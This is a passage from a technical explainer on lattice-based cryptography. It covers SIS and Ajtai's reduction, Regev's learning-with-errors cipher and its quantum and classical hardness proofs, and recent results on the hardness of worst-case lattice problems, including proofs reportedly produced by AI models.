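5. Combine the noise vectors using that answer and subtract the rounding errors, to get a lattice vector. If it is independent of the other n − 1 vectors, put it in place of the longest.

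**Uniform columns.** The solver has to work only on uniformly random tables. If s is at least the smoothing parameter, the table is within mε/2 of uniform. For n = 100 and m = 2,400, this distance is less than one in ten billion, so the solver succeeds almost as often as it would on uniformly random tables. With much narrower noise, the distribution of the columns would depend on the lattice, and a solver that works well on random tables might never succeed.

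The combined noise is very likely to be short, because the solver is given the columns but not the noise. Many noise vectors lead to the same position in the box, since adding any lattice vector to the noise leaves the position unchanged. The solver therefore can't choose multipliers that make the noise vectors line up, and they partly cancel, like steps in random directions. Except with exponentially small probability, the combined noise has length at most √(2n) times s times the length of the solution. For solutions of length √m, this bound is S/4 by the choice of s.

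**Small rounding errors.** Rounding down moves a point by at most n/q times the length of the longest basis vector, or n^1.5 × S/(2q). The absolute values of the solver's multipliers add up to at most m, so the total error is at most m times that distance. A modulus q of at least 2mn^1.5 keeps the total error below S/4. For n = 100, the values m = 2,400 and q = 4.8 million satisfy this condition. They also guarantee that solutions exist, since m is greater than n log₂ q, which is about 2,219. If q were much smaller, the rounding errors could exceed S and the new vector might be longer than the old one.

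**New directions.** A reduction must work with any solver, even an adversarial one. If the noise were so narrow that its position in the box revealed it completely, such a solver could always return solutions that gave the zero vector or combinations of vectors the reduction already had. Wider noise prevents this. A lemma in Regev's lecture notes shows that once the noise width s is at least √2 times the smoothing parameter, the new vector falls in any given (n − 1)-dimensional subspace with probability below 0.9. On average, at least one in ten correct answers therefore gives a vector the reduction can use.

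The new vector has length at most S/4 + S/4 = S/2. After n replacements, every vector in the set is at most half as long as the longest was before. From LLL's starting point, about n/2 halvings are enough, or about 5,000 replacements for n = 100. If the solver answers only one table in n^c, the reduction needs about n^c times as many calls.

The reduction can run without the value of the smoothing parameter. As S shrinks, so does s, and the guarantee holds until s falls below √2 times the smoothing parameter. By then S is less than 16√(nm) log₂ n times λₙ. Since m is slightly more than n log₂ q, this multiple of λₙ is proportional to n apart from logarithmic factors, which is written Õ(n).

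The result is weaker if the solver returns longer solutions. If they were ten times as long, the noise would have to be ten times narrower for the same S, so the vectors would stop shrinking at ten times the length. The modulus would also have to be ten times larger. For solutions of length β, the approximation factor is about β√n, again ignoring logarithms.

### What the theorem states

Ajtai gave a precise version in the 1998 lecture. There are constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ for which the following holds, with m = c₁n log n and q = n^c₂, both rounded down. Suppose an efficient algorithm, given a random table A, finds a solution of length at most n with probability at least 1/2. Then another efficient algorithm takes any n independent vectors of whole numbers and, for the lattice they generate, does three things:

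- it estimates the length of the shortest non-zero vector to within a factor n^c₃;
- it finds the shortest vector itself, if every vector up to n^c₃ times as long is parallel to it;
- it finds a basis at most n^c₃ times as long as the shortest one, measuring a basis by its longest vector.

The second algorithm fails with probability below 2^(−σ), where σ is the number of bits in the input. The theorem still holds if the solver's success rate is 1/n^c instead of 1/2, for any fixed c. This multiplies the second algorithm's running time by at most n^c and leaves the three constants unchanged. The theorem also holds if the solver returns longer solutions, up to a fixed power of n, but then all three constants depend on that power.

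Micciancio and Regev's version has a smaller approximation factor. Let q be a large enough fixed power of n, and m greater than n log₂ q. If an efficient algorithm finds solutions of length at most √m with probability at least 1/n^c for some fixed c, then another solves SIVP on every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor Õ(n). They proved the same for GapSVP. So if either problem is hard in the worst case at that factor, SIS is hard on average, and no efficient algorithm finds collisions in a randomly drawn hash function except with negligible probability.

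The worst-case and average-case problems here are different, unlike in a random self-reduction. The worst-case problem concerns lattices of dimension n, while an attacker faces a random lattice of dimension m. The reduction also works in only one direction, so SIS could be hard even if the worst-case problem is easy.

To generate a random instance together with a solution, as Ajtai required, a user draws all but the last column at random, picks a random subset of them, and sets the last column to minus the subset's sum. For example, if the columns are (3, 1), (5, 6) and (6, 3) and the subset is the first and third, the sum is (2, 4) modulo 7, so the last column is (5, 3) and (1, 0, 1, 1) is a solution. For large enough m, a table made this way is exponentially close to uniform, so the theorem still applies to anyone who doesn't know the subset. In *Generating Hard Instances of the Short Basis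 Problem* (1999), Ajtai extended the method to give the user a whole basis of short vectors, of length at most m^3.5, and suggested that this would suit cryptographic protocols better.

### How the factor came down

Ajtai's 1996 paper gave no explicit exponent for the approximation factor, but Cai worked out that the proof implies a factor of just under n^8 for short bases. In dimension 100 that is about 10^16, which is larger than the factor of 800 trillion that LLL guarantees. LLL therefore already solves the worst-case problem, and the theorem gives no reason to believe that the random problem is hard. This remains true until about dimension 110, where LLL's guaranteed factor becomes larger than n^8.

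The exponent was so large because the reduction uses cubes. In the simplified proof by Goldreich and colleagues, the reduction builds a near-cube of side n³S with lattice points at its corners and cuts it into q^n cells. It then draws random lattice points inside the near-cube and uses the position of each point's cell as a column of the SIS matrix. A SIS solution combines these points into one that lies within S/2 of a corner, and the difference between that point and the corner is the new, shorter vector.

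The cells must be much smaller than S, or the points' positions within them would add up to too long a vector. They must also be much larger than the gaps between lattice points, so that every cell holds nearly the same number of points and the columns come out uniform. A small shift can move many lattice points across a cube's sharp faces, so the cells must be many times larger than the gaps before the counts even out. The vectors stop shrinking once no cell size meets both requirements. Goldreich and colleagues get a factor of qn^6 in this way, with q at least about n^5 log n. They aimed for a short proof, and their factor is worse than the one implicit in Ajtai's proof.

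Jin-Yi Cai and Ajay Nerurkar kept the cubes and reduced the factor to n^(3.5+ε) for a short basis and n^(3+ε) for independent vectors, for any positive ε. In dimension 100, n^3.5 is 10 million. Much of the gain came from measuring each point's position from the centre of its cell instead of a corner. The offsets are then as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so they tend to cancel when the reduction adds them. Cai and Nerurkar also built a more regular near-cube and added several sampled points to make each column more uniform.

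Micciancio and Regev then removed the remaining excess in the approximation factor by using Gaussian noise. A Gaussian has no sharp edge, so it becomes uniform modulo the lattice at a width of only about log n times λₙ, whereas cubes had to be larger by a power of n. The rest of the factor comes from the lengths of the noise vectors and the solution, which each contribute about √n.

Brakerski, Golovnev and colleagues have since studied reductions that are allowed more than polynomial time. If a reduction can take 2^(εn) steps, they improve the factor by about √(n/log n), which would bring a factor near n down to near √n. The conclusion then needs the stronger assumption that the worst-case problem takes longer than 2^(εn) steps, because a reduction this slow wouldn't contradict a weaker one.

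### Dropping the modulus

*Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for SIS over Integers* (Draziotis and Gkogkou, March 2026) proves a version of the theorem in which the equations must hold exactly, without a modulus. The table A has random entries from 0 to Q − 1, and the solver must find a non-zero whole-number vector x with Ax = 0 and every entry at most β in absolute value. In the example with four columns modulo 7, the vector (1, −1, 1, 1) is no longer a solution because the first row adds up to 7, not 0. The vector (1, 0, −1, 1) solves the equations with or without the modulus.

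Draziotis and Gkogkou show that an efficient solver for tables with about n² columns gives an efficient algorithm for SIVP within a factor Õ(n^1.5) on any lattice of whole-number vectors. The proof follows the Gaussian method, but the columns now cancel exactly, so the reduction doesn't need to correct for whole multiples of q. They use Siegel's lemma to guarantee a solution with entries of at most (mQ)^(n/(m−n)). With m = n² + n, the exponent is 1/n, and if Q is a fixed power of n, the bound approaches 1 as n grows, so they set β to 2.

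Their reduction runs in a single pass instead of improving the basis in rounds, so Q must be at least n√m times the largest entry in the given basis. One distribution of random tables therefore covers only lattices whose given basis has entries up to a certain size, whereas in the modular theorem q depends only on n.

The existing theorem can be reused to show that the integer problem is hard. Every exact solution is also a solution modulo q, so an integer solver given a random SIS table with q = Q returns a solution to SIS. The integer problem is therefore at least as hard as the modular one. With n² columns and entries up to 2, the solution has length at most about 2n, and Micciancio and Regev's theorem for solutions of that length gives the same factor, about n^1.5. Draziotis and Gkogkou argue that the theorem can't simply be reused, because a short solution modulo q need not be a solution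 over the integers. That is true, but the hardness proof needs only the opposite direction, which they describe as immediate.

The extra √n comes from the number of columns, which could be much smaller. With exact sums, each entry of a subset's total lies between 0 and m(Q − 1), so two subsets must have the same total once m exceeds n log₂(mQ). For n = 100 and Q = 4.8 million, about 3,400 columns are enough, compared with about 2,200 modulo q. Using n log₂(mQ) columns in Draziotis and Gkogkou's length calculation brings the factor back to Õ(n). Dropping the modulus makes short solutions rarer and the hash function less compact, but it doesn't require a stronger worst-case assumption.

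Other random problems without a modulus are also hard if lattice problems are. In one, the solver must choose a sign, +1 or −1, for every column of a random table of numbers so that each row's signed sum is close to zero. With a single row, this means splitting a list of numbers into two groups with nearly equal totals. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning* (2025) derives nearly tight average-case hardness for both versions from worst-case lattice problems. The modulus matters much more in Regev's learning with errors. Jonathan Bootle and colleagues showed in 2018 that, without it, the problem can be solved efficiently under plausible conditions on the noise.

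## Regev's learning with errors: encryption from the same kind of assumption

Ajtai's theorem justifies a hash function, which nobody needs to reverse, but encryption needs a function that the receiver can reverse and an eavesdropper cannot. Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork built such a cipher on a worst-case lattice assumption in 1997, but its public keys grew roughly as n⁴. Regev's cryptosystem, based on his learning with errors problem (LWE), reduced this to about n². Like SIS, LWE involves random linear equations modulo q, but the solver has to find a fixed secret and the equations hold only approximately.

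### Equations with small errors

Suppose the secret is (3, 5) and the modulus is 17. To make a sample, the holder of the secret draws a random pair of numbers, computes its inner product with the secret, and adds a small error.

| Random vector | Inner product with (3, 5), modulo 17 | Error | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 7) | 7 | +1 | 8 |
| (11, 4) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (6, 13) | 15 | 0 | 15 |

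Only the first and last columns are public. In general, the secret s is a vector of n numbers modulo q. A sample is a pair (a, b), where a is a uniformly random vector of the same kind and b is the inner product of a and s plus an error e, modulo q. The error e is Gaussian noise of width αq, rounded to a whole number. The relative error α is the width as a share of the modulus.

Search LWE is the task of finding s from as many samples as the solver wants. Decision LWE is the task of distinguishing LWE samples from pairs in which b is uniformly random and independent of a. A decision solver succeeds if its probability of outputting "LWE" differs by a non-negligible amount between the two cases.

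A SIS solver would also solve decision LWE. In the table, (11, 4) and (6, 13) add up to (0, 0) modulo 17, so the multipliers 0, 1, 1 are a short SIS solution. Adding the corresponding published numbers, 1 and 15, cancels the secret and leaves only the combined errors, which come to 16, or −1 modulo 17. A total this close to zero suggests LWE samples, since random numbers would usually give a total farther from zero. The test works when the SIS solution is short enough that the combined errors stay well below q. LWE is therefore no harder than SIS at suitable sizes, so the hardness of LWE is the stronger assumption.

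### Why elimination fails

Without errors, the first two samples would give the equations 2s₁ + 7s₂ = 7 and 11s₁ + 4s₂ = 2. Multiplying the first by 9 turns it into s₁ + 12s₂ = 12, because 2 × 9 is 1 modulo 17. Subtracting 11 times this from the second equation leaves 8s₂ = 6, which gives s₂ = 5 and then s₁ = 3. With n unknowns, the same method needs about n equations and polynomial time.

With the published numbers 8 and 1 on the right-hand side, the same steps give (9, 1), which is not close to (3, 5). Multiplying the first equation by 9 also multiplies its error by 9, and the next step multiplies that error by 11. After a few such steps modulo 17, a small error can become any number.

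An attacker can instead try every possible secret and keep those that fit the samples with only small errors. Six of the 289 secrets fit all three samples with errors of at most 1, partly because the third vector is the negative of the second and adds little information. A fourth sample, in which (4, 9) gives 7, excludes all but (3, 5). A few samples can therefore determine the secret, but finding it this way means searching q^n possibilities.

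In *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024, a revision of the 2005 paper), Regev presents LWE as an extension of learning parity with noise (LPN) to larger moduli, and uses LPN to explain how errors build up. Elimination can find a set of equations whose vectors add to (1, 0, …, 0), so the sum of their right-hand sides is a guess at the first bit of the secret. If each equation is wrong one time in ten and the set contains 100 of them, the guess is right with probability only about 1/2 + 10^(−10). A majority vote would need on the order of 10^20 such sums.

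Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to add fewer equations. Their method collects an enormous number of samples, sorts them into groups that agree on a block of coordinates, and subtracts pairs within each group so that the block becomes zero. It then does the same for the next block. Each round only doubles the number of original equations in a combination, so each final combination needs only about √n of them. For LPN, this takes 2^(O(n/log n)) samples and steps, where O hides a constant factor. For LWE with a modulus that is a fixed power of n, a similar method takes 2^(O(n)).

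The security of learning with errors depends on the width of the errors. If every error e is −1, 0 or 1, then e(e − 1)(e + 1) = 0. Replacing e with b minus the inner product turns each sample into an exact cubic equation in the secret. An attacker can treat each product of secret numbers, such as s₁²s₂, as a separate unknown and solve for them all by ordinary elimination. There are nine unknowns for n = 2 and 176,850 for n = 100, so an attacker with that many samples and enough time would succeed. Sanjeev Arora and Rong Ge published this attack in 2011. Wider errors lead to equations of higher degree with many more unknowns, and once the width reaches about √n, the attack is no longer faster than exponential time. Regev's theorem, proved in 2005, requires a width slightly above √n.

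A newer attack also depends on narrow errors or a large modulus. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an algorithm that runs in 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps, where Θ means up to constant factors, and needs only slightly more than n samples. This is barely faster than exponential, since ln ln n is still below 2 at n = 1,000. When q is a fixed power of n, the proof covers only errors whose width grows more slowly than every power of n, which is too narrow for Regev's theorem. It covers wider errors only if q grows faster than every fixed power of n.

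### Encrypting one bit

In Regev's cipher, the secret s is the private key and a list of LWE samples is the public key. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random subset of the samples and adds them up, which gives another equation with a small error. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds half the modulus, rounded down, to the right-hand side.

Suppose the sender wants to encrypt a 1 and picks the first and third of the three samples above. The vectors add up to (8, 3), and the published numbers add up to 23, which is 6 modulo 17. The sender adds 8 to get the ciphertext (8, 3), 14. The receiver computes the inner product of (8, 3) with (3, 5), which is 39, or 5 modulo 17, and subtracts it from 14. The result, 9, is close to 8, so the bit is 1. For a 0, the ciphertext would have been (8, 3), 6, and the result would have been 1, which is close to zero.

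Decryption works as long as the errors in the chosen subset add up to less than about q/4. Regev uses a modulus q of about n² and a relative error α of 1/(√n log² n). For illustration, take n = 100, which is too small for real use, with q = 10,007 and logarithms to base 2. The errors have width 22.7 and standard deviation 9. If the public key has 1,500 samples, a typical subset contains 750 of them, and the standard deviation of their total error is about 250, a tenth of q/4, so decryption almost never fails. If α were much larger than 1/√n, the errors in a subset could hide the bit from the receiver as well as from an attacker.

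The security proof compares the genuine public key, which consists of LWE samples, with a key made of uniformly random pairs. With the random key, there are 2^1,500 subsets but only about 2^1,342 possible totals, so the total of a random subset is very nearly uniform, with a statistical distance from uniform of at most about 10^(−24) on average. Adding half the modulus to a uniform number leaves it uniform, so the ciphertext reveals almost nothing about the bit. If an eavesdropper can tell encrypted zeros from encrypted ones under the genuine key, their success rate therefore differs between the two keys, and measuring it solves decision LWE.

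Regev's security proof covers an eavesdropper who sees the public key and ciphertexts. An attacker who can also have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted can find the private key. Decrypting the vector (1, 0) with right-hand side c gives a result that depends on c − s₁, so the attacker can find s₁ by trying every c and seeing where the result changes. Chris Peikert and Brent Waters later built a cipher from LWE that withstands such attacks.

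In the example, the public key is about 265 kilobytes, and encrypting one bit produces 1,414 bits. Regev credits Ajtai with the idea that all users can share the same random vectors. Each user then publishes only the 1,500 right-hand sides, or about 21,000 bits. Peikert, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Waters used several secrets with the same vectors so that one ciphertext can carry many bits, which makes ciphertexts only a constant factor longer than the messages.

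### What Regev proved

Regev proved that if αq > 2√n and an efficient algorithm solves LWE with relative error α, then an efficient *quantum* algorithm solves GapSVP and SIVP on every n-dimensional lattice to within a factor Õ(n/α). A quantum computer uses quantum states instead of ordinary bits and can solve some problems, including factoring, much faster than any known method on a classical (ordinary) computer.

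For the cipher's relative error of about 1/√n, the approximation factor is Õ(n^1.5). This is √n times Micciancio and Regev's factor for SIS, so encryption relies on a somewhat stronger assumption than hashing. Ignoring the logarithms hidden by Õ, n/α is about 44,000 in dimension 100, far below the factor that LLL guarantees. The theorem doesn't cover modulus 2, so it isn't evidence that LPN is hard. Regev thought that proving hardness for smaller moduli would need substantially new ideas, and acknowledged that the problem might be easier there.

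Breaking the cipher solves decision LWE, while the theorem starts from a solver for search LWE. Two short reductions connect them.

**Random secrets from any secret.** A solver may work for only some secrets. The reduction hides s by picking a random vector t and adding the inner product of a and t to each b, which turns samples for s into samples for s + t. With t = (10, 4), the sample in which (2, 7) gives 8 becomes one in which (2, 7) gives 5, a sample for the secret (13, 9) with the same error of +1. Since s + t is uniformly random, a solver that works for a non-negligible share of secrets will succeed after enough choices of t, and subtracting t recovers s. The reduction can check a candidate on fresh samples, since the right secret leaves small errors and a wrong one leaves numbers spread over the whole range.

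This is a random self-reduction of the same kind as the one for discrete logarithms. It randomises only the secret, because the vectors are already random, and it does not connect the problem to lattices.

The reduction uses a decision solver to find the secret one number at a time. To test the guess s₁ = k, it draws a new random number r for each sample and adds r to the first entry of a and rk to b. If the guess is right, the result is a valid LWE sample for the same secret. If it is wrong, b is off by r times a non-zero number, which makes the sample uniformly random when q is prime. The decision solver can tell these two cases apart.

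For the sample in which (2, 7) gives 8, r = 5 changes the vector to (7, 7). The correct guess, 3, changes the right-hand side to 6, which is the new inner product, 5, plus the old error. The wrong guess 4 gives 11. Other values of r would give other wrong numbers, so over many samples the right-hand sides look random. The method needs at most q guesses for each of n numbers, or about a million for n = 100 and q = 10,007. This is efficient only because q is polynomial in n. In 2017, Peikert, Regev and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz gave a quantum reduction directly from lattice problems to decision LWE that works for any modulus, prime or not.

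### From lattice vectors to equations with errors

The main part of the proof finds short vectors in an arbitrary lattice L. It uses random lattice vectors whose probabilities follow the same Gaussian formula as the noise in the SIS reduction, with width r. When r is large enough, these vectors typically have length on the order of r√n, so samples from a narrow distribution are short lattice vectors.

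The reduction starts with samples of enormous width, which are easy to produce from the basis that LLL finds, and narrows them over 3n rounds. Each round uses the LWE solver to turn a batch of samples of width r into a new batch of width r√n/(αq). Because αq is greater than 2√n, each round cuts the width by more than half. The batch stays the same size because the reduction can reuse the whole old batch for each new sample. If the batch shrank each round, the reduction would need exponentially many samples at the start.

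The first half of a round is classical and builds a decoder for the dual lattice, whose vectors have whole-number inner products with those of L. Given a point x close to the dual lattice, the decoder finds the nearest dual vector w.

The lattice generated by (2, 1) and (−1, 2) shows how the equations arise. Its dual has the basis (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.4). Suppose the decoder receives x = (0.27, 2.67). The nearest dual vector is (0.2, 2.6), which is 3 times the first dual basis vector plus 5 times the second. In two dimensions it is easy to find by plotting the points, but the reduction needs a method that works in n dimensions, so it takes the inner product of x with each lattice vector in the batch. Three vectors chosen for this example give the following results.

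| Lattice vector | Copies of (2, 1) and (−1, 2) | The same modulo 17 | Inner product with x | Rounded, modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 16) | 2 and 7 | (2, 7) | 41.91 | 8 |
| (−16, 2) | −6 and 4 | (11, 4) | 1.02 | 1 |
| (33, −36) | 6 and −21 | (6, 13) | −87.21 | 15 |

The third and last columns contain the LWE samples from the start of this section, with the secret (3, 5). If x were (0.2, 2.6), the inner products would be the whole numbers 41, 2 and −87. Modulo 17, each equals the inner product of (3, 5) with the vector in the third column. The actual x is off by (0.07, 0.07), which produces the errors.

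The LWE solver requires uniformly random vectors and Gaussian errors of the right width. If r is more than √2 q times the smoothing parameter, the numbers of copies are almost uniform modulo q for any starting lattice. The errors are Gaussian because the lattice samples are, and their width is about r times the distance from x to w. The solver can therefore handle points at distances up to αq/r. For closer points the errors are too narrow, so the reduction adds noise. The right amount is unknown, but the reduction can try several amounts and check the answers.

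The solver returns the numbers of copies in w only modulo q. To find w itself, the reduction subtracts the known part of w from x and divides the result by q. This gives a point q times closer to the dual lattice, and the reduction repeats the process on that point. After n repetitions, the point is so close to a dual vector that an efficient method based on LLL can find that vector, and the reduction then works backwards to recover w.

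Without an LWE solver, the samples are enough to decode points only up to a distance of about 1/r. An earlier method by Dorit Aharonov and Regev uses the samples to estimate a function with a peak at every dual vector. From a nearby point one can climb to the peak, but further away the function is too flat to find the uphill direction from the estimate. Decoding at distance 1/r would lead to samples √n times wider than before. The solver increases the distance by a factor of αq, so αq has to exceed √n for a round to produce narrower samples.

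The final width is about √(2n)/α times the smoothing parameter, because the equations are reliable only above a minimum width. Samples of that final width have length around n/α times the smoothing parameter, which is at most about log n times λₙ. This gives the factor Õ(n/α).

### The quantum step

The second half of a round uses the decoder to produce narrower samples from L. Regev saw no classical use for the decoder, although it seems powerful, since the best known algorithms for its task take time exponential in the dimension. The obvious way to make a point near the dual lattice is to choose a dual vector w and add a short vector z. The decoder then returns w, which whoever made the point already knows.

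Recovering a known value can be useful on a quantum computer, because it lets the computer erase that value. A quantum register can hold a superposition, which gives every possible value a weight called an amplitude. Measuring the register returns one value, with probability proportional to the square of its amplitude's size. All operations before the measurement must be reversible, so the computer can erase a stored value w only if it can compute w again from what remains.

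To get samples of width r′, the procedure needs a decoder that works up to distance √n/r′. It has five steps, if we leave out how to represent an infinite lattice in a finite machine.

1. Put one register in an equal superposition of all dual vectors w, and another in a superposition of short vectors z with Gaussian amplitudes of width 1/r′.
2. Add the first register to the second, so that they hold w and w + z.
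3. Run the decoder on w + z to compute w, and subtract the result from the first register, which becomes zero.
4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform, an efficient operation that turns a repeating pattern into its frequencies, to the second register.
5. Measure the second register.

After the third step, the second register holds a pattern with a Gaussian peak around every dual vector. Its Fourier transform is concentrated on the vectors of L, with Gaussian amplitudes of width r′. In one dimension, narrow peaks at multiples of 1/5 become peaks at multiples of 5. The measurement therefore returns a lattice vector of the required kind, except that its distribution is narrower by a factor of √2, which doesn't affect the argument.

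If the computer skipped the third step, the first register would still record which dual vector each peak belonged to, so the peaks could not interfere. The Fourier transform would turn each peak separately into an ordinary Gaussian spread over all of space, and the measurement would return a random point with no connection to L.

Regev's proof involves a quantum computer, but encryption and decryption run on ordinary ones. The theorem would turn a fast classical LWE solver into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would not contradict the belief that these problems are hard for classical computers. To conclude that LWE is hard, cryptographers must therefore assume that GapSVP or SIVP is hard for quantum computers as well.

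Regev's main evidence for this assumption was that nobody knew a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that beat the classical ones. Regev guessed that the assumption was true but called the question one of the most important in quantum computing. Twenty years after the paper's first version, *Lattice-Based Cryptography* (Boudgoust, 2025) reported that quantum computers still offered no significant speed-up. *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) claims an efficient quantum algorithm that would solve both LWE and the worst-case problem, but the claim is disputed.

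Designers of quantum-resistant encryption need LWE to be hard for quantum computers anyway, so they give up little by assuming that the worst-case problems are too. A classical reduction would still be useful, because LWE would then remain secure against ordinary computers even if a quantum algorithm solved the worst-case problems.

### Reductions without a quantum computer

In 2009, Peikert found a classical use for the decoder. Its success gives information about the lattice, even if its answer reveals nothing new about a particular point. Suppose the lattice consists of the multiples of 5 on a line. Someone picks a random lattice point, adds a random number between −2 and 2, and gives the decoder the result, 11.6. The original point must have been 10. If the lattice had been all whole numbers, the point could equally well have been 10, 11, 12 or 13, and no decoder could be right more than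 about a quarter of the time.

The reduction runs this test in n dimensions with perturbations of a chosen length, using the LWE solver and samples from the dual to decode points near the lattice itself. The decoder works if all non-zero vectors are long, but it must often fail if the lattice has a sufficiently short vector, because several lattice points could then have produced the same perturbed point. The reduction can therefore use the success rate to answer the yes-or-no question in GapSVP, and it can estimate the shortest vector's length by trying different perturbation lengths.

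This approach produces no lattice vectors, so it can't solve SIVP. It also can't be repeated in rounds, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't supply narrower samples for the next round. The reduction has to use the samples it gets from LLL, which may be exponentially wider than the best possible. An offset of ordinary size then leads to an exponentially large error in the equation, and the modulus must be larger than that error. A modulus of about 2^(n/2) takes n/2 bits to write down, compared with about 2 log₂ n bits for Regev's, which for n = 100 is 50 bits compared with 14. Peikert could keep the modulus polynomial only by assuming that a less standard version of GapSVP is hard, in which the input includes a basis of guaranteed quality.

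Zvika Brakerski, Adeline Langlois, Peikert, Regev and Damien Stehlé removed the need for an exponential modulus in 2013. Their proof reduces LWE with a huge modulus to LWE with a small one by scaling the numbers down and rounding them. For example, if the secret is (1, 0, 1) and the modulus is 1,000, a sample in which (312, 845, 461) gives 777 has an error of 4, since 312 + 461 = 773. Dividing the modulus and the sample by 100 and rounding gives a sample modulo 10 in which (3, 8, 5) gives 8, which has no error because 3 + 5 = 8.

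Rounding changes each number in the vector by up to one half, and the secret multiplies these changes. If the secret consists of zeros and ones, the resulting errors remain small, but if its first number were 300, rounding 3.12 down to 3 would cause an error of 36, which is far too large modulo 10. The proof must therefore first convert the secret into zeros and ones. A secret of k numbers with about k/2 bits each contains on the order of k² bits, so the new secret needs on the order of k² entries.

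As a result, LWE in dimension n is classically at least as hard as GapSVP in dimension about √n. For n = 1,024, that dimension is 32, and a computer can quickly find the shortest vector of any 32-dimensional lattice. To rely on GapSVP in dimension 500, a designer would need an n of about 250,000. The classical theorem shows that the security of LWE grows with n if GapSVP is hard, but it doesn't support the security of keys of practical size. Like Peikert's result, it covers only GapSVP, while Regev's quantum reduction covers both problems and keeps the same dimension.

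The 2024 version of Regev's paper calls a classical proof of the full theorem an important open problem. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal version of its AI model Claude. The papers run to 541 pages, with 132 main theorems checked in the proof-checking language Lean, according to *人类最强加密防线被破解？* in the Chinese newsletter 每日天使 (2026). Most of the attention went to a quantum attack on Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are relatives of LWE with extra algebraic structure. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack exploits this structure, which ordinary LWE lacks.

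The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, had received the results two weeks earlier. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack, classical or quantum, on the mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. The group also reports that other findings in the papers strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems, which it considers meaningful evidence for their security against quantum computers. The group doesn't list the theorems or say whether they include a classical version of Regev's reduction.

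## How hard is the worst-case lattice problem?

Ajtai's and Regev's theorems transfer hardness from GapSVP and SIVP to random equations, so cryptographers have to assume that these two problems are hard. If every lattice problem were easy, the theorems would still be true but would not be evidence of security. No one knows how to prove the assumption. GapSVP is in NP, so a proof that no efficient algorithm solves it would also prove P ≠ NP. Regev's *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* gives the usual conjecture, that no efficient classical algorithm approximates either problem to within any fixed power of n, and a stronger version that includes quantum algorithms. The theorems need hardness only at particular approximation factors.

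### A scale of approximation factors

A factor of 1 requires finding a shortest vector exactly. Ajtai proved in 1998 that this is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. Other researchers later extended the result to every constant factor.

Efficient algorithms are known only for much larger factors. LLL repeatedly improves pairs of neighbouring basis vectors. Claus-Peter Schnorr generalised it to blocks of k vectors, and BKZ, the method that attackers use in practice, also works on blocks. The time needed to process a block grows exponentially with k, and the guaranteed factor is roughly k^(n/k). If k is about log n, the whole computation still takes polynomial time and the factor is e^(O(n log log n / log n)), slightly below exponential. *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) gives this as the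 best factor that any efficient algorithm, classical or quantum, has achieved for general lattices. Reducing the factor to a fixed power of n requires k to be a fixed fraction of n, which makes the running time exponential.

The factors cryptography needs lie between these two ends. The table leaves out logarithms and gives each factor's value in dimension 100 to show how far apart they are.

| Factor | At n = 100 | Status |
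|---|---|---|
| just under √n | just under 10 | NP-hard for the closest vector problem, since August 2026 |
| √n | 10 | not NP-hard, unless NP = coNP |
| n | 100 | needed for hash functions from SIS |
| n^1.5 | 1,000 | needed for Regev's cipher |
| n^4.5 | 1 billion | reached by a quantum algorithm that Chen withdrew |
| 2^((n−1)/2) | 800 trillion | guaranteed by LLL |

More elaborate schemes, such as those that compute on encrypted data, use smaller relative errors and therefore depend on larger factors than n^1.5.

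In August 2026, three papers appeared within about three days, each with a provable algorithm that finds an exact shortest vector in roughly 2^(0.7n) steps. The previous record for a provable algorithm, from 2015, was about 2^n. On the *Security Cryptography Whatever* podcast episode "AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert" (2026), Peikert said he saw no effect on security estimates, because unproven methods were already faster.

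The other development removed a lower bound. *(Gap/S)ETH Hardness of SVP* proves that finding shortest vectors takes exponential time if either of two conjectures about satisfiability holds. Both conjectures imply the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which satisfiability takes exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI has since refuted that hypothesis, as the Cryptography Incident Review Group mentions in a footnote, so both conjectures are false and the proofs, though still valid, no longer give a lower bound. The group also reports classical attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation and run in slightly less than exponential time. For general lattices, the refutation removes a reason to believe that finding short vectors must take exponential time.

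### NP-hardness almost up to √n

In the closest vector problem (CVP), the input is a lattice and a target point, and the task is to find a lattice point at most γ times as far from the target as the nearest one. Researchers had known since the late 1990s that CVP in dimension n is NP-hard for factors up to n^(c/log log n), for some constant c. This bound grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its Astra model that CVP is NP-hard for the factor n^(1/400). That factor is only about 1.01 in dimension 100, but it was the first fixed power of n for which hardness was proved.

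Peikert asked another model to improve the result and got n^(1/28) from more careful bookkeeping alone. Others reached n^(1/8). A few days later, someone known online as Mira had used models to prove NP-hardness for n^(1/2−ε), for every fixed ε > 0. Before August, Peikert would not have expected NP-hardness for even a tiny power of n.

The proof has to turn every logical formula into a lattice and a target. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the target must lie close to the lattice, and otherwise it must lie farther away by the factor γ. The reduction has to create this gap without first determining whether the formula is satisfiable. Earlier proofs needed complicated techniques to do this. Astra's proof encodes the formula and its clauses as Reed–Solomon codewords, which are lists of values of a low-degree polynomial. This produces a nearest-codeword problem, which an older reduction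 turns into CVP.

The result doesn't carry over to GapSVP or SIVP. CVP is at least as hard as both at the same factor, so its hardness doesn't imply theirs. CVP reduces to finding short vectors, but the reduction loses a factor of about √n or more, which covers the entire range of factors for which CVP is NP-hard. Peikert still finds the result reassuring because n is not far above √n, but calls this "kind of a vibes thing" and not a formal consequence.

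### Proving that a lattice has no short vector

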